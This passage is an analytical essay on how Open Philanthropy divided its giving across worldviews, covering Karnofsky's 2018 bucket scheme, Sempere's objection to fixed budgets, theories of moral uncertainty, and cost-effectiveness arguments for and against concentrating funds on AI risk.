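Karnofsky built the worldviews from two disagreements, over whether the long-run future should dominate giving and over whether animals count. These allow four combinations, but he merged the two that put the long-run future first, because people who hold either would want grants to improve the odds that civilization reaches a good and robust state, whatever they thought of animals. That left a longtermist worldview, a near-termist one that counts only people, and a near-termist one that also counts animals.

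A longtermist in this sense holds the moral view that bringing about a happy person who would otherwise never exist matters at least 1% as much as making an unhappy person happy. On method, a longtermist is willing to trust claims that philanthropy today can change the odds of a very large and happy future. A near-termist might count only the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. Karnofsky also allowed a version that counts future generations up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the number of people now alive.

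Karnofsky's own moral intuitions leaned against the longtermist view. But he put the chance that he would eventually change his mind at "easily over 10%," and thought he might then value preventing extinction at a trillion times what a count of present lives would suggest. A 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier gives an expected multiplier of a hundred billion. An ordinary expected-value calculation would therefore give all the money to the long-run future, based on a moral view he thought was probably wrong, and the buckets were meant to prevent this.

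### Setting the weights

The simplest plan would give each worldview an equal share of the money. Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy could do better by considering how plausible each worldview is and how much is at stake if it is right. He measured plausibility by credence, the probability that a person would endorse the worldview after long and careful reflection.

These two considerations can conflict. In Karnofsky's example, a donor has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but if B is right, its best grants do 1,000 times as much good as A's best grants would if A were right. Dividing the money by credence alone would give B 20%, while maximizing expected value would give it almost everything, because its grants are worth 250 times as much in expectation. Karnofsky expected to choose a split between these two, giving more money to the worldviews that the expected-value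 calculation favors, but less than it implies. He gave no formula, so nobody outside the organization could check whether a given share followed from its beliefs.

He also suggested treating the worldviews as agents with different goals who can make deals. For example, if each bucket had a manager, the longtermist and near-termist managers might agree that the longtermist bucket will get extra money if the risk of permanent collapse in the next century turns out to be above some level, and that the near-termist bucket will get extra if the risk turns out to be below another level.

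Both managers can gain from such a deal. Suppose each starts with $50 million, high and low risk are equally likely, and returns don't diminish. A near-termist dollar does 1 unit of good by near-termist standards either way. A longtermist dollar does 10 units by longtermist standards if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. The managers agree that the longtermist will get $70 million if the risk is high and $20 million if it is low. The near-termist gets the rest, which is $30 million or $80 million and averages $55 million. The longtermist's expected result rises from 275 million units to 360 million, even though the average longtermist budget falls to $45 million.

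Karnofsky proposed honoring a "fairness agreement" that the managers would have made before they knew how large the risks were, even though no one had actually made one. Under this agreement, the longtermist bucket should grow if the risks look worse than an uninformed person would have guessed. He thought this was the case in 2018, because if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were right, the time was unusually good for influencing the long-run future, and few other philanthropists were trying. But the size of the adjustment depends on what an uninformed person would have guessed, which is hard to determine, and Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues felt "quite unsettled" about how to identify these agreements.

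Staff were to write down their preferred allocations and credences, compare them and summarize the main disagreements, much as GiveWell's staff each enter their own values in its cost-effectiveness model. The donors behind Good Ventures would then decide.

### Outlier opportunities

Karnofsky wanted to fund the very best grants under every plausible worldview, even if another worldview was ahead on average. He thought a donor should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards to do an extraordinary amount by another's.

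In his example, a donor has $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free hens and GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 years of hen life per dollar, and the charities improve one year of human life for every $500. If a hen-year counts for 0.5% of a human-year, a dollar spent on the campaigns does as much good as improving 5 human-years, which is 2,500 times what the charities achieve. The donor then finds a neglected treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million. At 2 human-years per dollar, the treatment does 1,000 times as much good as the charities but only 40% as much as the hen campaigns, so under the default approach the donor turns it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

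Giving $1 million to the treatment takes only 1% of the money from the hens. The same argument supports keeping a small program in each worldview, because the first few million dollars may go toward hiring staff, finding the best grants and helping other donors give better. Karnofsky called this "highly debatable" for any particular case. The argument also gives little guidance on how to divide the bulk of the money, since most of it will go to ordinary grants.

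The choice is compatible with a fixed exchange rate between hens and people, though it looks inconsistent with the donor's stated values. The donor prefers the campaigns to ordinary global health grants, so they value a hen-year at no less than 0.0002% of a human-year. They prefer the rare-disease treatment to the campaigns, so they value a hen-year at no more than 0.2% of a human-year. Someone who valued it at 0.1% would make both choices. That valuation would no longer explain the donor's choices if grants as good as the treatment became plentiful and the donor still reserved half the money for hens, because doing so implies that a hen-year is worth at least 0.2% of a human-year.

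### Money set aside for other reasons

Some of the buckets in the plan didn't belong to any of the three worldviews. Karnofsky wanted to give a significant sum to "straightforward charity," by which he meant helping people in need for plain reasons, without exotic claims or much risk of self-deception. He admitted he had no fully satisfying argument for it. He tended to trust people more when they made unmistakable sacrifices to help the less fortunate, and his earlier self, less immersed in subjects such as AI risk, would have distrusted an organization that made none. The other board members, including Tuna and Moskovitz, shared the intuition but mostly not this reasoning. They probably agreed that without such giving they would worry more about fooling themselves, since much of Open Philanthropy's work had become so ambitious.

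Karnofsky thought that less than 1% of the capital would clearly be too little for this purpose and more than 50% too much, if other grants seemed likely to do far more good. He settled on 10%. The plan tied half of this to annual giving, so that at least 5% of each year's giving went to straightforward charity. GiveWell could recommend spending the other half quickly or slowly, depending on when it would help most. For 2017 this produced a grant of $75 million to GiveWell's top charities. A year later, with GiveWell now aiming to spend the flexible half within 15 years, the same method produced $64 million (Karnofsky 2018, *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). GiveWell said the 2017 sum was not based on how much more money the charities could use.

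Scientific research and policy work also had minimum budgets. Karnofsky wanted the organization to keep top scientific advisers, learn to judge research and policy grants, and be ready when that skill was needed to make grants under a worldview. He counted criminal justice reform as policy work.

| Purpose | How staff would judge a grant | Expected allocation in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run future | Improvement in the odds of a good long-term outcome for civilization | Probably at least 50% of available capital |
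| Straightforward charity | Number of people helped, and how much, by plain reasoning | About 10% of available capital |
| Near-term good, animals included | Benefits to people and animals within some decades | Substantial, but growth undecided |
| Near-term good, people only | Benefits to people within some decades | Undecided beyond straightforward charity |
| Policy | Practical value as well as direct effects | At least $50 million a year for about five years |
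| Scientific research | Practical value as well as direct effects | At least $50 million a year for about five years |

One grant could serve several of these purposes. A study of how to stop pandemics, for example, counts as science and may also protect the long-run future. The overlap matters because the yearly minimums for policy and science totaled $100 million. In 2018 the organization recommended about $70 million for GiveWell's charities and projects, and "well over" $100 million for everything else.

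The 50% longtermist share applied to all the capital the donors would ever give away, and Karnofsky thought their giving might not peak for ten years or more. He never promised that half of each year's grants would go to the long-run future, so the 50% figure can't be compared directly with a single year's grants. The gap between them could still be a fair cause for complaint if the money would have done more good early.

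### From three buckets to two portfolios

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported that during the first year the organization had decided "for now" to hold more money in reserve and keep most budgets level while it worked on its priorities. He thought longtermist work deserved a large allocation but could not absorb money as readily as near-termist work. He also announced research into the debatable beliefs behind the organization's priorities, such as the view that there was a real chance of transformative AI by 2036. This made the size of the longtermist bucket depend partly on forecasts, which is why critics of the organization's AI forecasts also care about its budgets.

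The resulting structure had two main parts, now called global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks. Farm animals and global health, which had belonged to different worldviews in the 2018 scheme, were now in the same portfolio. Berger, quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, gave the comparison between these two causes as an example of worldview diversification. He described the internal logic of many causes as "really compelling and a little bit totalizing," and said that a funder might not be ready to go all in on it. The shared portfolio gave one set of managers reason to compare the two causes, though it did not put them on a single scale. By 2023, Oehlsen's staff were comparing them at least roughly, as her estimate for the next dollar shows.

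In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger aimed to equalize marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, which partly restores the common standard that Karnofsky gave up in 2018. The problem of dividing money between worldviews remains, since the letter also mentions "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds." Berger expected these decisions to take up less attention in 2026, when nearly every fund had a larger budget. He wrote that many of the best grants had been far above the organization's bar but existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped start an organization. The scarce resource for such grants is the time of good staff. But worthwhile opportunities still greatly exceeded the money available, so a fund's share of the budget still mattered.

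### Sempere's objection

Nuño Sempere thinks that dividing money into fixed shares can waste it even by the standards of the worldviews that receive it. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* describes a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year. Sempere infers the funder's values from the grants it makes and those it turns down. In his example, the funder prefers 10 units of good in one cause to 2 in another, but prefers 3 units in the second to 5 in the first. A unit in the first cause must therefore be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second.

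The next year brings different opportunities, but the budgets stay the same, so the funder's choices imply a different range of exchange rates. If the two ranges overlap, some exchange rate fits both years and there may be no waste. If they don't, the funder could have had more of both kinds of good, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

Suppose that in year 1 the last dollar given to hens buys 100 units of hen welfare, and the last dollar given to people buys 1 unit of human welfare. In year 2, hen grants are less promising, so the last dollar given to hens buys only 20 units, while the last dollar given to people still buys 1. The funder moves $1 from people to hens in year 1 and $2 from hens to people in year 2.

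| Change | Hen-units | Human-units |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: move $1 from people to hens | +100 | −1 |
| Year 2: move $2 from hens to people | −40 | +2 |
| Total over both years | +60 | +1 |

The funder spends the same total in each year, and nobody has to decide how many hens are worth one person. The hen program gets a dollar less over the two years but still achieves more. Both programs would gain from any deal that returns more than $1 but less than $5 to people in year 2.

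Each additional dollar moved gains less, because returns diminish. Suppose each program starts with $50 million a year, returns are logarithmic, and the last dollars buy the amounts above. The best rearrangement that leaves people no worse off gives hens about $65.5 million in year 1 and $27.5 million in year 2. This helps hens as much as a 13% larger budget in both years would. If money does only twice as much for hens in year 1 as in year 2, instead of five times as much, the gain equals a budget increase of about 3%.

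So the waste is large only when the relative value of causes changes a lot. Sempere did not measure such changes at Open Philanthropy, and he wrote that he had little insight into its inner workings. His evidence was the 2018 post, specifically the decision to drop the single benchmark and the principle of outlier opportunities. The relative value of hen grants did fall after 2016, which suggests that spending more on hens early and repaying the money to human causes later might have helped both hens and people. But Open Philanthropy's own spending caused part of the fall, and new advocacy groups may have been unable to use much more money at once.

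### What a funder could do about it

The most direct remedy is to let each program save and borrow. A commenter on Sempere's essay pointed out that a funder with one worldview would waste money in the same way if it spent a fixed amount every year. In the example above, the hen program could move $1 from year 2 to year 1 and gain 80 hen-units without reducing the money for people. The 2018 plan allowed something like this. Staff would compare a longtermist grant now with the last longtermist dollar they expected to spend, and would save the money if the grant fell short. The flexible half of straightforward charity worked the same way, so Open Philanthropy's plan was less rigid than the scheme Sempere criticized.

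In practice the budgets were fairly rigid. Karnofsky wanted them to be stable from year to year, partly because the specialists in each cause knew things about their grants that staff elsewhere did not, which made it impractical to compare every grant with all the others. He also wanted to spread large changes over several years. Steady budgets also help the groups that receive the money. In the 13% example, funding for hen groups falls by more than half between the two years, and some might not survive it. A commenter wrote that it would be hard to keep animal organizations running if their funding jumped between $20 million and $300 million. Sempere agreed, and suggested counting the value of committed funding when comparing grants, or rebalancing only every few years.

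The commenter who proposed borrowing across years also favored trades between worldviews, but warned that they need great care. Suppose people who hold the AI worldview grow more alarmed each year, and each year borrow from the farm animal budget, promising to repay it when they are less worried. If they are badly mistaken, they may never repay. Separate buckets exist partly to protect animals from this kind of mistake. The commenter suggested asking the borrowers for concrete predictions about what would make them more or less alarmed, but thought this would take a lot of new intellectual work. If the alarm is justified, however, then as the danger grows, a funder that keeps the buckets separate gives up more and more safety, by the borrowers' own estimate, for each extra year of better life for farm animals.

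A funder has to estimate the gains from a trade before making it. Sempere thinks such estimates are fairly advanced in global health, at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for the long-run future. He recommended investing in better ones, and worked for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which was trying to produce them. When the total budget changes, as it did after FTX collapsed, the value of the last dollar changes in every cause, so a funder would also have to forecast its own future income. Sempere conceded that the forecasting tools for this did not exist. His objection gives a funder a reason to compare grants across global health and farm animal welfare, where the estimates are better, but much less guidance on trading either of them against AI safety.

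Sempere thinks trading doesn't fix the underlying problem. The exchange rate that managers negotiate will depend on their skill and stubbornness, and he calls such rates "dangling." He would rather have a funder work out how much it values each kind of good and stick to the answer. His critics replied that this assumes the funder has one coherent set of values. Someone torn between moral views may have several, with no best way to combine them, and bargaining may be a fair description of how such a person should decide.

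### Models from moral philosophy

Philosophers call this situation moral uncertainty and have proposed several ways of acting under it. One popular proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a moral theory favors an act, and the person averages it across theories, weighted by their credence in each. This resembles Karnofsky's default approach and has the same weaknesses. It needs a common unit across theories, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous can dominate every decision even if the person thinks it very unlikely to be true, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

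Splitting money in proportion to credence avoids both. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, name Tuna and Moskovitz as donors who apparently give this way. They found that no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported the practice, although donors had used something like it to distribute billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy's plan also took account of stakes, so it did not follow credence alone. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant show that splitting by credence alone can go badly wrong when grants work against each other. A donor torn between wanting more births and wanting fewer might give half her money to fertility programs and half to contraception, and achieve nothing. Malaria nets would be better by both of her moral views, though neither ranks nets first. Open Philanthropy's main causes don't cancel out so directly, so the example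 counts more strongly against splitting as a general rule than against this funder's use of it.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes and propose compromises. They negotiate as though each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. But the option with the most votes wins, so the person never acts on a fringe option chosen by lottery.

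The parliament has the flaw that Sempere found in fixed budgets. If it meets separately for each decision, a theory keeps the same number of delegates however much the decision matters to it. Delegates can't give way on a minor question today in return for a major one next year, so the person may end up with a series of choices that every theory considers worse than another available series. The flaw disappears if the parliament settles a whole lifetime of decisions at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord link the flaw to the fact that a theory can't gain delegates by claiming higher stakes, which is also what prevents fanaticism. Open Philanthropy faced the same tradeoff, because fixed budgets protect each cause from exaggerated claims about the stakes elsewhere but also stop the funder from responding when the stakes really do change.

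Bargaining theory offers a way to set the terms of a trade without a common unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version of a formula by the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

where *u* is how good the option is according to each theory, *d* is how good the outcome would be if the theories failed to agree, and *p* is the person's credence in each theory.

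Applied to the hen example, the formula gives the number of dollars people should get back in year 2 for the $1 that hens receive in year 1. If *x* dollars come back, hens gain 100 − 20*x* units and people gain *x* − 1. With equal credence in the two worldviews, the product of these gains is largest at *x* = 3, where hens gain 40 units and people gain 2. Each side gets half of the most it could have gained. If the funder has 75% credence in the human-centered worldview, *x* rises to 4, and people get three-quarters of their possible gain. The result doesn't depend on how stubborn either side is, which answers part of Sempere's complaint about dangling values.

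The answer still depends on what happens if there is no agreement. The calculation above assumes that the fixed budgets would stay in place. Someone who thinks those budgets were unfair would choose a different starting point and get different terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered several starting points, including the worst outcome for every theory and a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. They found no obvious fact that settles the choice. Their 2019 draft tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) wrote that it seemed to them an open question which of the two is superior.

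## The argument for giving most of the money to AI risk

When the managers of several worldviews bargain over a budget, each usually gets some of it. Some critics think a donor has no duty to divide money this way. In their view, an altruist has no reason to hedge for its own sake, and the best causes do hundreds or thousands of times as much good per dollar as ordinary ones. AI may kill everyone, perhaps soon, and few donors are paying to prevent it. The critics conclude that each additional dollar should go to AI risk until returns there fall to the level of other causes.

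Few rationalists have explicitly argued that Open Philanthropy should give most of its money to AI risk. Yudkowsky's post of December 2025 is about what the organization believed, and Dickens's post on how a large donor should choose causes mostly compares helping hens with helping prisoners. The closest to an explicit complaint about breadth is in the *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Karnofsky that his team's short investigations covered "the GCRs that knowably don't matter, according to where most of the value is." GCRs are global catastrophic risks, such as severe climate change. Muehlhauser was talking about research time at GiveWell Labs, before the first AI grants. The rest of the case for concentration comes from general essays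 about giving by Yudkowsky and Dickens, which they did not write to criticize an AI budget.

### No reason to hedge

In Yudkowsky's *Feeling Moral* (2015), the reader can either save 400 people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people choose the certain option, although the gamble saves 450 lives on average. When the same choice is described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people take the gamble. Yudkowsky attributes the preference for certainty to how a plan feels. He advises readers to "shut up and multiply," because he thinks such feelings count for nothing against a human life.

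The calculation assumes that the five-hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first. Money is different, since a second $10,000 helps a poor person less than the first. Dickens points out that this is why people are cautious with their own income, but that it doesn't apply to good done for others. A donor who doubts that anyone can reduce the risk of extinction might add some criminal justice grants to be sure of achieving something. Dickens calls this confused, because the aim is to do as much good as possible on average, not to improve the odds of doing at least some good.

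Karnofsky accepted all of this in 2016, when he wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, so the premise rebuts a defense he never used. It also leaves out that a donor to AI safety has to guess the odds, which are given in Yudkowsky's gamble.

Yudkowsky had already applied the idea to a large fortune in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009). He advises an imaginary new billionaire to pursue warm feelings, status and expected good separately, because a single donation meant to achieve all three will do poorly on each. The billionaire can give $10,000 anonymously to a struggling student for warm feelings and $100,000 to a fashionable prize for status. The rest should go to the charities that do the most expected good per dollar, "until their marginal efficiency drops below that of the next charity on the list."

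Yudkowsky allows about 5% for warm feelings, because they help a person stay altruistic. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan to give 10% of its capital to straightforward charity is similar in spirit, since it was partly meant to make the donors worry less about fooling themselves. Yudkowsky's advice is harder to reconcile with the idea that funding popular causes builds a funder's credibility. He would probably count that as buying status, and ask whether a smaller sum could have bought as much.

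### Gaps too large for diminishing returns

Karnofsky conceded that a gap of orders of magnitude between worldviews would probably outweigh diminishing returns, and Dickens tried to show that such gaps exist. Open Philanthropy had roughly estimated that a program for reducing imprisonment spared someone a year in prison for every $29. It estimated that cage-free campaigns spared hens 38 to 250 years of confinement per dollar, or about 1,100 to 7,200 years for $29. To prefer the prison grant, a donor has to think that sparing a person a year in prison is at least 1,100 to 7,200 times as good as sparing a hen a year in a cage.

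Dickens worked with a roughly thousandfold advantage. He doubted that returns to animal advocacy would fall that far before funding for the whole field had grown at least ten times. This was a cautious guess. If returns are logarithmic, funding would have to grow a thousand times before the value of the next dollar fell a thousandfold. On Karnofsky's curve, where ten times the money does twice the good, it would have to grow nearly 20,000 times.

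Dickens compared AI safety with biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous pathogens. The US government was spending about $6 billion a year on biosecurity, while AI safety research received less than $10 million. In a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, the median respondent thought superintelligent AI was more than twice as likely as pandemics to cause human extinction. Dickens inferred that the two fields should get similar amounts unless AI safety was a much simpler problem. He thought the two together could absorb the roughly $200 million a year that Open Philanthropy could afford, without much loss of value per dollar.

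His figures imply that the next dollar for AI safety is 600 times as useful as the next dollar for biosecurity, assuming logarithmic returns and equal stakes. This ratio overstates AI safety's advantage, because biosecurity money also guards against outbreaks that could never end humanity, and a tiny field can't sensibly spend billions at once. The figures are also old, and each tenfold increase in AI safety funding since then would cut the advantage by a factor of ten.

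Dickens also considered defenses of a broad portfolio that don't depend on diminishing returns. A donor might give more weight to people than to hens, or to the living than to the unborn. Dickens agreed with the philosopher Peter Singer that an interest counts equally whoever has it, and added that partiality might explain choosing prisoners over hens but wouldn't explain funding both. A donor torn between moral views might instead divide the money in proportion to their confidence in each. Someone 90% confident that all generations matter equally, and 10% confident that only living people matter, would spend $900,000 of every $1 million according to the first view and $100,000 according to the second. Dickens had doubts about this method, but he noted that even if it is right, it can't justify spending heavily on the present generation alone. The defense he found most persuasive was that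 several weak reasons might together justify a broad portfolio, but he still thought they fell short.

A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy's founders had wanted it to stay open to any cause rather than become a foundation for whichever cause looked best that year. Grants also bring prestige, and a small grant may bring nearly as much as a large one. Dickens replied that some of these were reasons to spend relatively little on the less promising causes. He also doubted that making grants could teach a funder whether to put the far future first, because the answer depends on theory and on effects too distant to measure.

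### Why AI and not some other danger

A donor who puts humanity's survival first could still spread the money over many dangers. In the 2014 conversation, Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human power over the environment, flat for most of history and very steep since the Industrial Revolution. He thought nobody really knew why this growth began, so any disaster of unprecedented size might end it for good. He therefore saw little point in distinguishing risks that could kill everyone from those that would cause a lesser catastrophe.

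Yudkowsky answered that if most of the value lies in what humanity might go on to do, an event with a 90% chance of preventing it matters 90 times as much as an event with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the math but thought there was too much guesswork to tell the dangers apart so precisely. Both also thought that extinction was only a small part of the danger from climate change and bioterrorism. But Yudkowsky expected the events that settle humanity's future to come from something with no precedent in current trends, such as an AI that improves itself. *Longtermists should work on AI* gives a similar ranking, arguing that pathogens are very unlikely to cause extinction in the next few decades, while transformative AI will probably arrive in that time.

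Some people in effective altruism expect AI to change the world very quickly. Ajeya Cotra told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there is a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from the hunter-gatherers' world. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, told Jay Michaelson in an interview that the chance of far more powerful AI within two to five years was one in three or higher. Both estimates concern how fast AI will advance. Open Philanthropy's staff and its critics have disagreed about that, and about whether such AI would kill people.

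### Counting people who might live

The most ambitious version of the argument counts everyone who could live if humanity survives and settles other star systems. Karnofsky, describing it to Yudkowsky, put the number of future lives at something like 10^50. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he thought creating a person was worth less than saving a life, though by less than a factor of ten. Karnofsky accepted the idea for the sake of argument but called it very speculative, since people could dispute both the number of lives and the value of creating them.

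In the 2021 interview that Eevee summarized, Cotra said that most reasonable ways of comparing the worldviews and multiplying through would give all the money to the longtermist one. She also said the argument needs a time when humanity has become so advanced and widespread that little could destroy it, and that a long succession of generations is not enough.

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends on how much risk comes later. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century forever, and someone cuts this century's risk to 9%. Humanity's expected future grows by about ten years, because some later disaster will probably end it anyway. If humanity would instead be safe for a million centuries after this one, the same cut adds a million years.

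With numbers like these, almost any chance of helping outweighs almost anything else. A 1 in 10^40 chance of securing 10^50 lives is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. Yudkowsky described the problem with this reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger asks him for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large for anyone to write out. The number has a very short description, and a formal version of Occam's razor assigns higher probabilities to claims with shorter descriptions. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so multiplying the two implies that he should pay. Yudkowsky thought paying was absurd but admitted that he had no satisfactory account of why.

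*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic in the original Pascal's mugging with plausible facts about the long-term future. A mugger in a pub asks for a pint, and his argument relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act will change humanity's future. A longtermist can't dismiss this argument simply by calling him a liar.

Yudkowsky's answer is that work on AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In *The Pascal’s wager fallacy fallacy* (2009), he objected to people who reject an argument because it resembles Pascal's bet on an infinite reward, without checking how likely the reward is. He later wrote that he would not take up a long-term project for a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, because some other project ought to have better odds. He was discussing a talk that supported his institute by multiplying four guesses:

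| Guess in the talk | Probability |
|---|---|
| People eventually build advanced AI | 80% |
| It would kill us if it had no safeguards | 80% |
| People manage to build the safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason they manage | 30% |
| All four together | About 8% |

He didn't necessarily agree with the result, but he thought a chance of that size was an ordinary reason to act, as it is for someone founding an internet company. A commenter disputed the last guess, which was 30%. For a donation to matter that much, the commenter argued, humanity would have to survive with the institute and die without it, and few donors can be 30% sure that they have picked such an organization. Yudkowsky replied that 30% was arguably too low, because hardly anyone else had worked on the problem. His reply was stronger when the field was tiny than it is now that donors can choose among many groups.

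One donation still changes the odds very little. If $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, each dollar lowers it by 1 in 10 trillion. Yudkowsky argued that this is true of any large project that either succeeds or fails, and that a donor should judge the whole effort. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares donating to voting, since people can have good reason to vote even though one vote almost never decides an election.

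Two other writers have suggested how small a probability must be before it raises the problems of Pascal's wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* puts the threshold far below 1 in 10,000, a probability that people used to numbers can still reason about, unlike 1 in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts it no higher than about 1 in a million. That is roughly the chance per century that a planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth, and most people are glad that astronomers watch for those.

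### Counting only people alive now

The argument also works without counting future generations. Suppose $1 billion would lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 1 in 10,000. About 8 billion people are alive, so the money would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that its grants from 2022 to 2024 saved lives at an average cost of $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the program. At that cost, $1 billion would save roughly 180,000 to 290,000 lives.

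| GiveWell program | Cost per life saved | Cut in extinction risk that $1 billion must buy to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 1 in 44,000 |

The hypothetical grant is therefore about three to four times as good as these programs on average. But GiveWell said on its podcast that saving a life with vitamin A costs anywhere from $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the location, and the AI grant does less good per dollar than vitamin A in the cheapest locations.

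Counting lives instead of years of life also makes AI risk work look better compared with GiveWell's programs. Those programs mostly save young children, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age, possibly decades from now. If ages were spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone would otherwise die at 80, a later catastrophe would take fewer years from people alive today.

| Years until the catastrophe | Average years lost per person now alive | Cost per year of life saved by the $1 billion |
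|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | $31 |
| 10 | 31 | $41 |
| 20 | 23 | $56 |
| 30 | 16 | $80 |
| 50 | 6 | $222 |

Open Philanthropy's bar for global health works out to about $50 per extra year of healthy life. On these assumptions, the AI grant meets that bar only if the catastrophe would come within about 17 years. Counting children born before the catastrophe would make the grant more cost-effective at later dates. For someone who cares only about people now alive, the case for funding AI risk work depends heavily on the catastrophe coming soon, whereas a longtermist can be nearly indifferent to whether it comes in 10 years or 50.

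Counting only the living avoids a large moral disagreement, though Yudkowsky himself thinks it badly understates the stakes. A donor can think that AI risk competes with malaria nets without valuing unborn people or believing that humanity will settle the galaxy. AI risk can then be a leading cause under the near-termist worldviews too, so a funder that keeps separate buckets has no moral reason to pay for AI work only from the longtermist one.

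The methodological objection still stands, because nobody has measured the effect of $1 billion on the chance of extinction. Cotra described near-termists as people who may doubt that anyone can reduce extinction risk, or who distrust work without good feedback. GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A rests on 11 large randomized trials, which together show about a 20% fall in child mortality. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the organization had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believed the money had saved over 100,000 lives. That figure is also an estimate, but other researchers can check the trials behind it.

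The guess looks less plausible the smaller the danger is. To match a program that saves a life for $4,500, $1 billion must cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 36,000. If that chance is 10%, the money has to remove only 1/3,600 of the risk. If it is 1 in 10,000, the money has to remove more than a quarter of the risk, which is hard to believe of any research program.

A donor who allows for failure can often still prefer AI. If the $1 billion has only a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and otherwise achieves nothing, the cost per life rises to $2,500. The possibility of harm matters more. Some rationalists think certain kinds of safety research speed up dangerous AI. If the money has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the cost is $6,250 per life, which is higher than all four of GiveWell's averages.

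### Other causes that can use the argument

Advocates for farm animals can accept all of this reasoning and argue that the money should go to animals instead. If Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of one cent per hen-year is right and a year of human life is worth 100 hen-years, each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns did as much good as adding a year of human life. The AI grant costs $56 per year of life added if the catastrophe is 20 years away. Open Philanthropy later estimated that the gap between animal and global health grants had narrowed to within a factor of ten for the next dollar. Even so, animal campaigns could be several times better than the AI grant for a donor who counts only creatures now alive.

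It is then hard to defend concentrating on AI without counting future generations again or giving animals very little weight. Cotra said that even if animals mattered 0.001% as much as people, a near-termist who included them should spend the vast majority of the money on them. That goes too far for hens, because at that weight and at 2016 prices, hen campaigns would have done only a tenth as much good per dollar as malaria nets.

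Dickens extended the reasoning from farm animals to wild ones. He suggested that if society is willing to spend $30 a year on each prisoner, it should be willing to spend at least $1 on each of the roughly one quadrillion wild vertebrates, which comes to more than the world's economic output. He admitted that this was a bad estimate, because the size of a problem doesn't show how much good money can do about it, and he thought the next dollar was probably better spent on AI safety. The same caution applies to AI. A donor can judge what is at stake from the number of people a catastrophe would kill, but the value of a grant depends just as much on whether it changes the odds.

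Supporters of global health can use Yudkowsky's method as legitimately as anyone. His own example in *Feeling Moral* compares raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending it on mosquito nets that would save some 200 children, at about $3,500 each. The same multiplication can favor mosquito nets, hen welfare or AI risk, depending on the probabilities and moral weights a person starts with.

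The calculation that counts only people alive today also limits how much money AI risk should get. If AI risk work saves a life for $1,250 at the margin and returns are logarithmic, it beats bed nets, at $4,500 a life, only until the field's funding has grown 3.6 times. A field that spends $300 million a year could take another $780 million before bed nets did as much good per dollar. A donor with $500 million a year would give it all to AI risk, while a donor with $2 billion a year would give AI risk less than 40% and spend the rest on global health.

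## The charge that Open Philanthropy misjudged AI

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on December 20, 2025, Yudkowsky objects to the view of AI that he thinks decided who got Open Philanthropy's AI money. He doesn't complain in the post about its money for hens or malaria nets.

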